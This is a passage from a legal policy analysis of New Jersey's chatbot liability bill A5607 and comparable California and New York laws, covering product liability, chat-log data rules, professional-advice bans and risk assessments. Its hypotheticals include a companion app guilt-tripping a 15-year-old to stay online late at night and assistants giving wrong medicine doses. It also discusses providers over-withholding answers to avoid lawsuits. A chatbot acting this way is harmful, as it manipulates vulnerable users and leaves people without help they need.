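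A5607 would remove the dispute over whether the assistant is a product. The retailer would clearly be a provider, and so would the developer unless a court accepted that it had supplied only a model. If she had to prove a defect, she could rely on the same strong argument about the label. Otherwise, she would have to prove only that the assistant caused her liver damage. Even so, both companies could argue that she caused it herself by ignoring the label.

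**California.** If the customer lived in Sacramento, SB 243 and Adam's Law would not help her, because the assistant is a customer service bot and neither law covers wrong dosages. She could sue for negligence or strict product liability, but the companies would compare the assistant to the mushroom encyclopedia. She could respond that a book gives every reader the same text, while the assistant generated an answer to her own question and had access to the correct dosage. California has no procedure like New Jersey's affidavit for innocent sellers, so if the assistant is a product, the retailer would be strictly liable along with the manufacturer.

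In New York, Article 47 would not cover the assistant and S9051B protects only minors, so the customer would again have to rely on ordinary tort law. If S7263 became law, it might give her a direct claim against the retailer. The retailer would probably argue that repeating the directions for an over-the-counter medicine is not the practice of medicine.

The states would also differ in how they treat her failure to read the label. The last column shows what she would receive if the companies were liable and a jury found her 60 percent to blame.

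| Law | Is the assistant a product? | What she must prove, besides causation | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey now | Unsettled | Negligence, or a defect if it is a product | Nothing for negligence; $200,000 in a product case |
| A5607 | Yes | Probably a defect | $200,000, if the usual product rules apply |
| California | Unsettled | Negligence, or a defect if it is a product | $80,000 |
| New York | Unsettled | Negligence, or a defect if it is a product | $80,000 |

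The difference is so large because New Jersey ignores a user's ordinary carelessness in a product case. If she had read the label and decided to trust the assistant instead, the companies could argue that she knew of the danger, and she might lose part or all of the award. California and New York reduce damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault in both kinds of case, but they do not deny her damages altogether just because her share was the larger one.

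### The dispute over strict liability

The fullest public argument over A5607's central clause took place in Illinois, where HB5044 consists of little more than that clause and a right to sue. The House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on March 27, but supporters and opponents still submitted testimony in early May (Illinois General Assembly, *HB5044*, 2026).

NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, called it a basic error to treat AI systems as products. It argued that a brake pad stays the same after it leaves the factory and fails in predictable ways, while an AI system changes with updates and can give an answer that helps one user and harms another. It also argued that no developer can foresee every failure, that negligence and fraud law already compensate people for real wrongdoing, and that HB5044 would replace those laws with "absolute responsibility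 for uncontrollable harms".

The comparison with brake pads proves less than NetChoice suggests. Medicines also help some people and harm others, and product liability law handles this mainly through warnings. Unpredictability is not a clear reason to excuse the manufacturer either. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a California case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor argued for strict liability partly because a manufacturer can anticipate some dangers that the public cannot, and can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot company with millions of users.

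NetChoice also complained that HB5044 doesn't define what it means for a provider to cause an injury. It said the bill appears to make a provider liable even if the user misused the chatbot, ignored warnings or suffered harm unrelated to its design. That overstates the problem, because HB5044 applies only to an injury that the provider "causes", which excludes unrelated harm. The bill does leave gaps for misuse and ignored warnings, because it lacks the template's provision preserving existing defenses. A court would probably still apply those defenses, but an amendment would be safer.

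The objection about scope also has some force. HB5044 uses the template's definition of a chatbot, which NetChoice argued could reach search engines, autocomplete and even a GPS device's spoken directions. A search engine that answers questions in full sentences does simulate a conversation, though a list of search results does not obviously do so.

A stronger argument is that companies would make their products less useful. In testimony against a separate chatbot liability bill in Minnesota, NetChoice (2026) warned that companies would "over-censor or withdraw beneficial tools". Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about medicines correctly but gives ten wrong answers that injure people. Under strict liability, its provider would have to pay for the ten injuries but would earn little from helping everyone else. The provider might stop the chatbot from answering such questions, and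 some users would guess their doses instead. Under negligence law, a careful provider could let it keep answering. The risk is smaller if plaintiffs must prove a defect, because a provider would then owe nothing for a reasonably safe design.

Kara Williams, testifying for HB5044, called it a step toward "accountability for tech companies" and justice for people who had suffered severe harm (EPIC, 2026). Supporters also say strict liability would not drive chatbots off the market. Winters and colleagues describe their template as a way to encourage safer technology without outlawing chatbots.

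The supporters' best answer to NetChoice's confidence in negligence law is that carelessness is hard for an injured user to prove. The user has to show what the company knew, what it tested and why it released the product, and most of that evidence is in the company's files. If the company was careful, the user bears the whole cost of the injury. However, a plaintiff who has to prove a design defect also needs much of that evidence, so A5607 would help less on this point if courts read a defect requirement into it.

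A similar proposal in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim, according to Product Law Perspective. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) instead calls for a statutory duty of care, so that companies could not treat safety as voluntary. Under an ordinary duty of care, the provider whose chatbot correctly repeated the ibuprofen label would not be liable to the allergic user. The retailer in the acetaminophen case could also avoid liability if it showed that it had tested the assistant properly and that reasonable testing would have missed the error.

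## What providers may do with users' conversations

A5607 would restrict what companies do with every user's conversations, including those of adults. The four enacted chatbot laws have few data rules, and nearly all of those protect only minors. General privacy law regulates some of the same conduct, but in New Jersey and California it mostly lets a company use ordinary personal data until the person objects.

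The official statement of A5607 that Pizarro reprints gives some of the data rules in full but barely describes others. For example, it states that the bill bars providers from processing chat logs "under certain circumstances regarding advertisements" but doesn't name the circumstances. Giella reports that the bill restricts the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, and the use of children's personal data. Section 2 of the January template covers the same subjects, so it is the best guide to the missing details, although New Jersey may have changed them.

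### Where consent makes a difference

The table combines the official statement with the details in the template.

| Practice | What consent changes | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Using personal data from outside the chat to shape answers | Allows it, but only if the user's request also requires the data | None |
| Using chat logs to choose or tailor ads | Nothing | Unpaid promotion does not count as advertising |
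| Training on an adult's chats | Allows it | Safety testing and safety fixes |
| Training on a minor's chats | Nothing, even if a parent agrees | Safety testing and safety fixes |
| Any other processing of a child's chats or personal data | A parent's consent allows it | None |
| Profiling a user's personality or behavior | Nothing | Profiling that the user's request requires, or that protects users |
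| Selling chat logs | Allows a disclosure that the user directs | Contractors that process data for the provider |
| Keeping chat logs for more than two years | Nothing | Retention that the law requires |

Winters and colleagues define affirmative consent as a clear act by which a user freely agrees to one specific request. The provider must make the request in a separate, plain-language notice, and refusing must not take more steps than agreeing. Silence, continued use and acceptance of general terms of use do not count. The template has no provision on withdrawing consent.

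Half of the practices in the table are banned even if the user consents. This is stricter than most American privacy law, which lets people agree to almost any use of their data. The ban protects users who click "agree" without reading, but it also prevents others from knowingly accepting targeted ads in return for a free service.

### Personal data from outside the conversation

A provider could use what a user types, says or uploads to answer that user. According to the official statement, it could use any other personal data only if the data is necessary to fulfill the user's express request and the user has given affirmative consent.

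If a user asks for tomorrow's weather, the chatbot could ask permission to use the phone's location. It could not use the location to bring up nearby restaurants unprompted, even if the user had agreed to share it. A company that also runs a social network could not let its chatbot use a user's old posts to make small talk.

Oddly, the rule requires the user's consent to use other people's data, because the template defines personal data as information linked to any identifiable individual. If an employee asks an office assistant to find a free hour in a colleague's calendar, the assistant needs consent from the employee, but not from the colleague, to use the colleague's data. The definition excludes publicly available information, so the assistant doesn't need consent to use a senator's voting record.

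### Advertising

The template forbids providers from using chat logs to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise, or how to present the ad. Winters and colleagues note that Meta has already started using chats for targeted advertising.

The rule also covers ads based only on the user's current question, because the template counts the latest message as part of the chat log. If someone asked a chatbot to compare running shoes, the provider could not show them a shoe ad based on that question. Search engines have sold this kind of ad for decades.

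A provider could still show every user the same ad. It could apparently also choose ads based on a user's location or purchases, as long as this did not amount to profiling, because the advertising rule applies only to chat logs. The template limits "advertisement" to promotion that a provider displays in exchange for money or something else of value, so a banner for the provider's own premium plan would probably not count.

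Losing relevant ads would cost free services the most. Their providers may raise prices or cut free use, which would first affect the users least able to pay. But people tell chatbots about divorces and debts in more detail than they would type into a search box, so an ad based on a chat can be far more intrusive than one based on a search.

### Training and retaliation

The template defines training as using users' inputs to adjust or modify a model. A provider would need an adult user's affirmative consent to train on their chats, and it could not train on the chats of a user it knows, or should know, is under 18.

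Two parts of this definition could weaken the rule:

- It excludes changes that address "identified risks of harm to users". A company could train on chats without consent to stop a model from giving dangerous medical advice, which is sensible, but it might also describe ordinary improvements as safety work.
- It covers only the user's input. A company that trained a model on the chatbot's own answers, perhaps choosing the ones users liked best, could argue that it was not training on input data at all.

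According to the official statement, a provider could not discriminate or retaliate against a user for refusing to let it train on their chat logs or personal data. The template gives denial of service, different prices and lower quality as examples. A provider therefore could not offer a cheaper plan to users who let it train on their chats. The rule does not cover refusing consent to other uses of data. If a user refused to share their location, for example, the chatbot could give them a less precise weather forecast.

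### Children's data

The template bars providers from processing the chat log or personal data of a user they know or should know is a child, unless a parent or guardian gives affirmative consent. It lets legislators set the age at 13 or 18. Neither the official statement nor the news coverage gives the age New Jersey chose.

The choice of age matters because "processing" includes any use or storage of data. A chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, so a child below the chosen age could not use a chatbot without a parent's permission. Setting the age at 13 would make the rule similar to the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which already requires parental consent before an online service knowingly collects personal information from children under 13. If New Jersey chose 18, a 17-year-old would need a parent's consent to ask for help with an essay. The same would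 apply to asking what to do about violence at home, because the template has no exception for such questions.

### Profiling

Winters and colleagues define profiling as processing data to detect and classify someone's personality or behavioral characteristics. A provider could profile a user only as far as necessary to fulfill an express request. The official statement applies the same limit to using an existing classification.

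Suppose a language app records that a student gives up easily and responds well to praise. If she had asked for lessons adapted to how she learns, the record would probably be necessary to provide them. If the app made the record to decide when to send her a reminder, it would be forbidden.

In the narrower June version, Winters and colleagues restrict only inferences about a user's emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities. A note that someone shops late at night could be profiling under the January wording but probably not under the June one. Under the January wording, which New Jersey's statement follows, profiling need not be extensive or harmful, although EPIC describes A5607 as limiting "extensive harmful profiling".

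Both versions exempt the processing of chat logs for user safety, so a provider could still scan conversations for signs that a user is suicidal. The crisis protocols in California and New York depend on this scanning.

### Selling and keeping chat logs

A5607 would forbid providers from selling chat logs. The template defines selling as exchanging data for money or anything else of value, or making it available to a third party on those terms. A provider could still send logs to a contractor that processes them for it, and a user could direct the provider to pass data to someone else, such as a travel agent.

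General privacy statutes, including California's and New Jersey's, usually exempt the transfer of customer data in a merger or bankruptcy. The template has no such exemption, so a company that bought a failed chatbot business could not simply acquire the chat logs along with the business's other assets. Attorneys general in New York and other states fear such a transfer if Character.AI is sold. A bankruptcy court would still have to decide how far the state's rule bound it.

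The ban applies only to chat logs, so it might not cover selling a conclusion drawn from a chat, such as that a user is probably pregnant. The profiling rule might not cover that conclusion either, because pregnancy is not a personality or behavioral characteristic.

New Jersey departs most clearly from the template by cutting the retention limit from ten years to two. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep chats for five years if the consumer allowed training, which fits the June template but not A5607. The statement's only exception, for retention that the law requires, would presumably cover a court order to preserve evidence and Adam's Law, which makes operators keep some records about a child's death or serious self-harm for at least three years.

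The short limit reduces what a hacker could steal or an investigator could demand. But a novelist who has worked on a book with a chatbot for three years could download her early chats but not keep them on the service. The limit could also destroy evidence. New Jersey generally gives an injured person two years to sue, and gives minors longer, so a chat that harmed a 14-year-old could be deleted well before the deadline to sue. A company must preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but it may not know that anyone was hurt.

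### Access and security

Users could download their chat logs at any time, and a provider could not retaliate against them for doing so. The template gives them access to logs that the provider "has retained", so a provider that deleted a chat immediately would have nothing to hand over. New Jersey's official statement instead requires a provider "to retain" logs in a portable format and make them available.

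If the bill itself has that wording, it could require providers to keep chats they would otherwise delete, including those in temporary or incognito modes. The sponsors probably meant only to regulate the format, and could make this clear by restoring the template's phrase.

Access is also harder to provide when people chat without an account, because a provider that can't tell which logs belong to the person asking might send someone's private conversations to a stranger. The New Jersey statement mentions only chat logs, while the June template extends access to all the personal data a provider has retained about the user, which would let people see inferences as well as conversations.

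Neither version of the template gives users a right to have a chat deleted before the limit expires, and the official statement does not mention one.

The security program must include administrative, technical and physical safeguards, such as limits on which employees can read chats, encryption, and locked server rooms. The safeguards must be proportionate to the volume and nature of the data, so a companion app with a million users would need stronger protection than a shop's chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. The template also requires the provider to publish the written program on its website. The official statement omits this requirement, and publishing a security program in full detail would help attackers.

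### Whether the government would need a wiretap warrant

The template bars government entities from compelling access to chat logs without a wiretap warrant. These warrants are harder to get than ordinary search warrants because, under federal law, investigators generally have to show that other methods have failed or are unlikely to work, and they can get a wiretap order only for certain crimes.

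New Jersey may have dropped this rule. Neither the official statement on the bill nor EPIC's summary mentions it, although the statement covers details as minor as the format of downloads. The bill itself could still include the rule. If it doesn't, A5607 would protect conversations from the companies that hold them, but police could still get them under existing law.

The sponsors might have left the rule out for a practical reason. The attorney general is also a government entity, so the rule, read literally, would stop the attorney general from demanding chat logs to check whether a provider had violated A5607 without a wiretap warrant.

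The rule is also weaker than its drafters say. Winters and colleagues list a ban on companies giving law enforcement access to chats without a proper warrant among the bill's highlights, but the operative text only limits what a government entity may compel. A company could still hand over chats voluntarily if no other law prevented it.

### One conversation from entry to deletion

Suppose New Jersey enacts A5607 with the template's details. A 40-year-old man in Camden uses a free assistant with memory to find stretches for a sore knee. He mentions that he is training for a half-marathon and usually quits when things go badly.

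Many consumer chatbots train on conversations unless the user finds a setting and turns it off. A5607 would require the setting to be off until the user turned it on, and a box that the company had already checked would not count as consent.

When it answers, the assistant can use everything the user typed. It cannot consult his shopping history to find out which shoes he owns unless he asks it to and consents. A maker of knee braces cannot pay for placement beside the answer based on his mention of his knee.

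**Memory.** An assistant saves the notes "training for a half-marathon" and "gets discouraged easily" about a user for later chats. A month later, the user asks for a dinner recipe, and the assistant suggests pasta because of the race.

The template does not mention memory by name. The first note repeats what he typed, so it is arguably still input data that the assistant could use without further consent. The bill's highlights support this reading by describing the first rule as covering personal data "from outside of chatbot interactions". The second note is an inference, which the template counts as personal data, so the assistant would need both an express request and consent to use it in an answer. The second note also classifies his personality, which makes it profiling. He could solve the problem by asking the assistant to remember how he handles setbacks.

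A provider would therefore have to separate what users have told the chatbot from what the chatbot has concluded about them. This is difficult because memory systems often store reworded summaries of chats. Some providers might turn memory off in New Jersey unless a user asked for it. That would fit the stated aim of the data limits, which is to reduce "manipulative companion-like features".

If the user agreed to it, the provider can use the chat to train its next model. The template does not require the provider to undo this if the user changes their mind, and removing one conversation's influence from a finished model is very hard.

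**Deletion.** The provider must delete the chat after two years. The official statement does not specify whether the two years run from each message or from the end of the conversation, which matters if he keeps returning to the same one. The first memory note should be deleted too, because it records what he typed. The provider might be able to keep the second, which describes his character, because the retention limit covers chat logs and not all personal data.

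### Data rules in the California and New York chatbot laws

*Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists data protection as one of six kinds of requirement in American chatbot legislation. Data protection is a small part of the four enacted laws.

SB 243's one express rule about users' data is that an operator's annual report to the state may not include "any identifiers or personal information about users". This limits what the state receives, but SB 243 does not stop an operator from training on the chats or selling them.

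Article 47 has no comparable rule. Its definition of an AI companion includes a chatbot's memory of earlier interactions, but the law does not restrict what the operator does with that memory.

Adam's Law goes much further for children. It requires memory to be off by default, and Ashurst Perkins Coie notes that the enacted law includes advertising and data restrictions. An analysis of an earlier version of the bill, published by the California Legislature, describes a ban on using a child's data to target ads at that child, including "product placement in conversational chats". It also describes a ban on selling, sharing or using a child's personal information for any purpose not expressly authorized. These limits begin on July 1, 2027.

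The memory rule in the final version of S9051B limits only how platforms use minors' data, although Bloomberg Government reported in June that the bill would forbid them to retain it. The law also requires the deletion of age-check data. It does not directly regulate the use of conversations for advertising or training, or their sale.

These laws therefore give a 30-year-old who confides in a companion app almost no protection for the conversation. A5607 would add the most for such users. It would add less for a 15-year-old in California, and Adam's Law is stricter than A5607 about memory.

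### What general privacy law already requires

Chatbot companies also have to obey general privacy statutes. New Jersey's Data Privacy Act took effect on January 15, 2025, according to Recording Law's *New Jersey AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*. It covers companies that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 New Jersey consumers, or 25,000 if they also profit from selling that data. People can see, correct, download and delete their data, and can opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. The right to delete would fill the gap in A5607.

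The act requires consent before a company uses sensitive data, which includes information about health, sexual orientation and religion. Much of what people confide in a chatbot falls into those categories, so A5607 would change less for the most intimate chats than for ordinary ones. The act's definition of targeted advertising excludes ads based on a person's activity on the company's own service, so users generally cannot use the opt-out to stop a chatbot company from choosing ads based on their chats with its chatbot. The act also does not protect people acting as employees, whereas the template protects every natural person who uses a chatbot.

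The California Consumer Privacy Act gives similar rights and covers businesses with annual revenue above roughly $26 million, as well as some smaller ones that trade heavily in data. Companies must limit their use of personal information to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate, and disclose how long they keep it. They may offer a lower price to people who share data if the discount reflects the data's value. A5607 would not allow such discounts in exchange for data used in training. Since 2025, the California act has stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it.

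New York appears to have no comparable privacy statute for adults. Its Child Data Protection Act, in effect since June 2025, protects users under 18 if the operator knows their age or the service is aimed mainly at minors. For users aged 13 to 17, an operator needs informed consent unless the processing is strictly necessary for a permitted purpose, such as providing the service the user asked for. Advertising, research and development do not count as permitted internal operations, so training a new model on a teenager's chats would normally require consent, which the teenager can give. The template would not let anyone consent to this use.

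The next table shows how the rules apply to a large provider. It assumes that A5607 follows the template.

| Practice | New Jersey now | A5607 | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an adult's ads from chats with the same chatbot | Usually allowed; consent for sensitive data | Forbidden | Usually allowed; users can limit use of sensitive data | No specific rule |
| Training on an adult's chats by default | Usually allowed; consent for sensitive data | Consent required | Usually allowed after notice | No specific rule |
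| Training on a 15-year-old's chats | Usually allowed; consent for sensitive data | Forbidden | Adam's Law restricts it from July 2027 | The teenager's consent required |
| Selling an adult's chat logs | Allowed until the user opts out; consent for sensitive data | Forbidden | Allowed until the user opts out | No specific rule |
| Keeping an adult's chats for three years | Allowed if reasonably necessary | Forbidden unless the law requires it | Allowed if reasonably necessary | No specific limit |

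New Jersey's rules on minors will change whether or not A5607 passes. Governor Sherrill signed A4015, the New Jersey Kids Code Act, on August 11, 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *New Jersey Enacts Children's Online Safety Package, Including New Design Code Requirements* (2026), the act imposes safety, privacy and data-use requirements on certain online services from September 1, 2027. If both measures covered a chatbot, its provider would have to meet the stricter rule on each point, unless legislators coordinated the two.

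### Whether rules about age lead to more data collection

A common privacy objection to laws that protect minors is that a company has to find out which users are minors. It may ask everyone for an identity document or a face scan, or analyze their conversations for clues. Adults then give up information so that the company can comply with a privacy law, and hackers can steal that information from whoever stores it.

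The objection applies to A5607 even though the official statement does not mention age checks. A provider breaks the template's rules if it "should know" a user's age from objective circumstances. A user's mention of eighth-grade homework is such a circumstance, so a cautious company would scan conversations for it. The profiling rule would not stop this scanning, because it exempts processing done to comply with the act.

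The published response from EPIC defends the bill's liability rules and does not meet this point.

A better reply is that most of the template's data rules apply to users of any age. Winters and colleagues say that they intentionally protect all users. A provider can stop selling chat logs, and delete them after two years, without knowing anyone's age. It can also comply with the ban on training on minors' chats by not training on any user's chats. The "should know" standard requires a company to draw fair conclusions from the information it already has, which is less demanding than verifying every user's age.

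This reply works for training but not for parental consent. A provider cannot avoid age checks by treating everyone as a child, because every adult would then need a parent's permission to use the chatbot. It would have to distinguish children from adults and then verify that the person giving consent is the child's parent, which takes even more data. The objection would be hard to answer if New Jersey set the age at 18, but if it chose 13, many providers could rely on the steps they already take under federal law.

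New York's S9051B reduces the risk by making operators delete age-check data immediately and forbidding other uses of it. Neither the template nor the official statement of A5607 has such a rule. The two-year limit would not help either, because an identity document uploaded on a separate verification page is probably not part of a chat log.

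## Rules on what chatbots say and how they are tested

A5607 would regulate what chatbots say much less closely than what providers do with conversations. It would bar providers from presenting a chatbot's answers as professional advice and require them to test their chatbots monthly, mostly against standards the attorney general has not yet written. It does not appear to require a crisis protocol or limit sexual content, as the California and New York laws do.

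### Posing as a licensed professional

Giella reports that the bill would prevent providers from presenting a chatbot's output as professional advice. The official statement, which Pizarro reprints, refers to "content" requirements but does not describe this one, so the bill's exact wording is uncertain.

The rule may resemble the January template by Winters and colleagues, which forbids any "term, letter, or phrase" that indicates or implies that a chatbot's output comes from a licensed professional, is endorsed by one or is equivalent to a professional's work. The ban covers advertising and the interface as well as the chatbot's answers. It names health care, law, accounting and financial planning, and leaves space for legislators to add other professions their state licenses.

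Under that wording, a provider could not call its chatbot "Dr. Anna", put "Esq." after its name or advertise "tax advice as good as your accountant's". The chatbot could still explain what a statin does or tell a user to see a doctor. It could also suggest a diagnosis, as long as nothing implied that a doctor was involved or that the diagnosis was as good as a doctor's. The provider could call the chatbot "your AI personal trainer", because New Jersey does not license personal trainers.

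Some true statements would probably breach the rule. If a clinic's physicians checked a chatbot's answers, the clinic could not advertise that, because the template bans any suggestion of professional endorsement, even an accurate one. "Our model passed the bar exam" is a harder case because it reports a test result, but many readers would take it to mean that the model is as good as a lawyer.

Fiction is another difficulty. If a novelist asks for a scene in a hospital and the chatbot writes "As your doctor, I advise rest", the line does not imply to the novelist that a doctor is giving advice. A court could take that context into account. The provider would have a weaker defense if the novelist then asked about their own chest pain and the chatbot answered in character.

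The template treats any claim that a user's chats are confidential as a breach of the same rule. "Whatever you tell me stays between us" would be a breach, but "we encrypt your chats" probably would not. People expect doctors and lawyers to keep what they are told confidential, and the law often protects it. Conversations with a chatbot generally have no such protection, and a court can order the company to produce them. The ban seems too broad for a service that stores chats only on the user's own phone and cannot read them. Neither Giella nor the official statement mentions confidentiality, so New Jersey may not have kept this part.

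A separate California law, AB 489, already has a similar rule for health care. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* says it prohibits anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from stating or implying that a licensed health care professional provides the output. The template would go further mainly by also covering law, accounting and finance.

### New York's bill on substantive advice

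New York's S7263 would restrict the advice itself, however the company labels it. The bill would bar a chatbot's "proprietor" from providing a "substantive" response that would be unauthorized practice of a licensed profession if a person gave it (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). Arnall Golden Gregory lists medicine, law, dentistry, psychology and social work among the professions covered.

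A proprietor is anyone who owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the underlying technology to others. If a retailer licensed a model for its shopping assistant, the retailer would be a proprietor but the model's developer would not. A5607 would probably cover both. OpenAI would still be the proprietor of ChatGPT because it operates the chatbot itself.

The sponsors argue that professional advice should come only from licensed humans. In their memo, they quote a February 2025 *New York Times* report on warnings by the American Psychological Association, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*.

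The table compares S7263 with the template's rule, which A5607 may have changed.

| What the company or chatbot says | Template | S7263 |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm Dr. Lee. How can I help?" | Breach | No breach until advice follows |
| "I'm an AI, not a doctor. You have strep throat. Take this antibiotic twice a day." | No breach | Probably a breach |
| "Doctors usually treat strep throat with antibiotics. Ask yours for a test." | No breach | Probably no breach |
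| "Contracts as good as a lawyer's, in minutes" | Breach | No breach by the slogan, but perhaps by the contracts |
| "Our chats are confidential." | Breach | No breach |

The example in the second row is the best argument for S7263. A sick person may follow a confident diagnosis despite the disclaimer, and the template's rule would not stop the chatbot from giving it.

S7263's weakness is that the line between information and professional practice is unclear. New York defines the practice of medicine as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for a physical condition, which could describe much ordinary talk about health. In 1967, the state's highest court held that *How to Avoid Probate!*, a do-it-yourself book, was not unauthorized practice of law because its author was not advising any particular person. But a chatbot that reads a tenant's eviction notice and tells her how to answer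 it is giving her individual advice. If the company turned off such answers to avoid being sued, a tenant who could not afford a lawyer could lose the only help she had.

A5607 would let a chatbot answer a tenant's legal question or a patient's medical question, but the provider would be liable if the answer caused an injury. That seems better for medical questions, because it gives companies a reason to make answers accurate rather than just withhold them. It would help less with legal questions, because bad legal advice usually causes purely financial losses, which New Jersey's existing product liability law does not cover.

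The New York bill S7263 dates from April 2025 and has an Assembly counterpart, A6545, according to PPC Land's *New York's chatbot liability bill reaches Senate floor threatening AI providers*. The law firm Dechert reported that the bill advanced to third reading on the Senate floor, the stage before a vote, on March 4, 2026. It does not appear to have passed the legislature since. If it doesn't pass by the end of the year, when New York's two-year legislative session ends, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January.

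### The notice that a chatbot is not human

The template requires providers to tell users that they are interacting with a chatbot, not a human. The notice must appear before the first output, every hour after that, and each time a user asks whether the chatbot is a real person. It must be in the language of the conversation, in type at least as large as any other text on the interface. S7263, which is older than the template, has nearly the same rule on language and type size, so Winters and colleagues may have borrowed theirs from it.

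It is unclear whether A5607 kept this hourly notice. Neither the official statement nor Giella mentions it, which is some evidence that the sponsors dropped it, since it is one of the template's most visible duties. But the statement also omits the rule on professional advice that Giella reports, so it may have left out the notice too.

A5607's sponsors may have left this subject to another bill. New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 4732* (2026) would require operators of AI companions to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. Marisa Sweeney sponsors both bills. Unlike the template's notice, the notice in No. 4732 would not cover every chatbot.

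An adult who chatted with a companion for three hours would get four notices under the template (one at the start and one after each hour) and two under New York's Article 47. The same adult might get none under California's SB 243, which requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled.

### Monthly risk assessments

According to the official statement, a provider would have to assess its chatbot every month for risks of harm to users, mitigate any risks as the attorney general's rules require, and publish "certain information" about the chatbot on its website.

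California's Adam's Law requires a risk assessment when an operator releases or substantially changes a chatbot that children can use. An earlier version of the law would have required one every year, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*. A5607 would require twelve assessments a year for every chatbot, including those that only adults use and those that have not changed.

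Frequent testing is useful because a chatbot's risks can change without a new release. Users find new ways around its safeguards, and a business can rewrite its instructions within hours. But a monthly schedule makes little sense for simple products. A hotel whose chatbot answers questions about breakfast would have to assess it as often as OpenAI assesses ChatGPT. The hotel's software vendor and the model's developer might also have to assess the same chatbot every month.

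The official statement does not mention an independent auditor, so providers would apparently assess their own products. Adam's Law has the same weakness at the assessment stage, but it adds an outside audit later, at least for larger operators.

A5607's liability rule would partly make up for this. A provider that missed a risk would still be liable for a resulting injury, so it would gain little by not looking for risks. But a provider's findings could also be used against it. If a retailer's assessment found in March that its assistant sometimes misstates dosages, and a customer followed a wrong dosage in April, her lawyer could use the assessment to show that the retailer knew about the problem. A cautious company might respond by fixing the problem quickly, or by testing narrowly and writing little down.

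### What the attorney general would decide

The template leaves nearly all the substance of these duties to the attorney general, who must describe the relevant risks, choose the metrics for assessing them and specify what providers publish. The attorney general may also adopt any other rules needed to implement the act. The official statement of A5607 mentions rules from the attorney general only in connection with mitigation. The bill itself may therefore specify more of these details, but the statement does not define "harm" or name any test.

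Until the rules exist, a provider cannot know which harms it has to look for. Suicide would surely be among them, but "harm" could also include financial scams, damaged reputations or lost sleep. The June template by Winters and colleagues is more specific. It lists death, suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies that need urgent treatment. It also includes emotional dependence, such as relying on a chatbot as a main source of support, and compulsive use that significantly affects activities such as sleeping, eating or working.

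The metrics could matter even more than the list of harms. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, the chatbots referred the suicidal user to outside help in nearly every first reply, but their behavior differed once the user refused. A metric that covered only first replies would miss that difference.

It is also unknown how much risk the rules would let a provider leave in place. No chatbot can be made harmless to everyone, so the rules would need to set an acceptable failure rate, require particular safeguards, or require only reasonable efforts. They would also need to specify whether a hotel could rely on an assessment by its chatbot's developer.

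The public information duty would help parents compare products if companies published failure rates, but it would be of little use if they published only a general page about their commitment to safety. Detailed test results might also show people how to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

New Jersey agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 30 days before adopting it, and the process often takes much longer. The state's Data Privacy Act took effect in January 2025, but the state did not propose rules under it until June. Under the official statement's wording, providers might have to begin monthly assessments as soon as A5607 took effect, but they would not have to mitigate what they found until the rules were ready. They would still be liable for injuries in the meantime.

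A good reason to leave the details to the attorney general is that a test written into a statute in 2026 could be obsolete within a year. But a later attorney general could then weaken the requirements without a vote in the legislature.

### Duties that A5607 does not state

California and New York impose several duties that the official statement of A5607 does not mention. The January template lacks them too, so the omission is probably not an oversight.

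| Duty | Where it applies | Would A5607's duty to prevent injury cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol and referrals | SB 243; Article 47 | Partly, after someone is hurt |
| Break reminders or time limits for minors | SB 243 until the end of 2026; Adam's Law from July 2027 | Hardly |
| Limits on sexual material for minors | SB 243 until the end of 2026; S9051B from January 2027; Adam's Law from July 2027 | Only if it causes provable harm |
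| Limits on manipulative features for minors | S9051B from January 2027; Adam's Law from July 2027 | Only if they cause provable harm |
| Age checks, or children's protections for everyone | Adam's Law and S9051B from January 2027 | No |
| Settings that only a parent can change | Adam's Law from July 2027 | No |
| Independent audits | Adam's Law, with the first due by January 2029 | No |
| Annual reports on crisis referrals | SB 243 from July 2027 | No |

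A5607's supporters could respond that a company liable for every injury its chatbot causes would adopt crisis protocols and similar safeguards without being told to. This is plausible for the most serious harms. A company that expects to be sued over a suicide has a strong reason to detect suicidal users, and it might build something better than the referral that California and New York require. A general duty also protects adults and covers dangers that no legislature has thought to list, such as a chatbot that reinforces an adult's delusions.

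However, the duty to prevent injury can be enforced mainly after someone has been hurt. A companion app with no crisis protocol violates SB 243 and Article 47 from its first day. Under A5607, the same app would not breach this duty until it injured a user, and the user or the family would then have to prove that the app caused the injury. A small company that could not pay a large judgment might take that risk.

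The duty is weakest against manipulation. Suppose a companion app tells a 15-year-old at 1 a.m. every night that it will be lonely if she logs off. New York's S9051B will bar this, and California's Adam's Law will require reasonable measures against similar behavior. In New Jersey, she would have to show an injury, and losing sleep and seeing less of her friends would be weak grounds for a lawsuit. The company also has a commercial reason to keep the message. Brinsa observes that many product teams have treated simulated emotions and flattery as selling points.

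Similarly, sexual role-play with a minor might cause emotional harm that New Jersey's product liability law recognizes, but the family would first have to discover the role-play and then connect the harm to the chatbot. A ban applies even if the family does neither.

The attorney general could fill some of these gaps by rule. If the rules listed suicide and emotional dependence as risks of harm, they could require companies to mitigate those risks by referring users to crisis services or by ending guilt-inducing messages. Companies would probably challenge rules that went much beyond the statute, and age checks for every user would be hard to justify as a way to mitigate a particular risk.

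The legislature could act more directly by adding the June template's duty to disable risky features for minors, or by passing A5272, the separate bill on AI companions. According to FastDemocracy, that bill has been in the Assembly Science, Innovation and Technology Committee since June.

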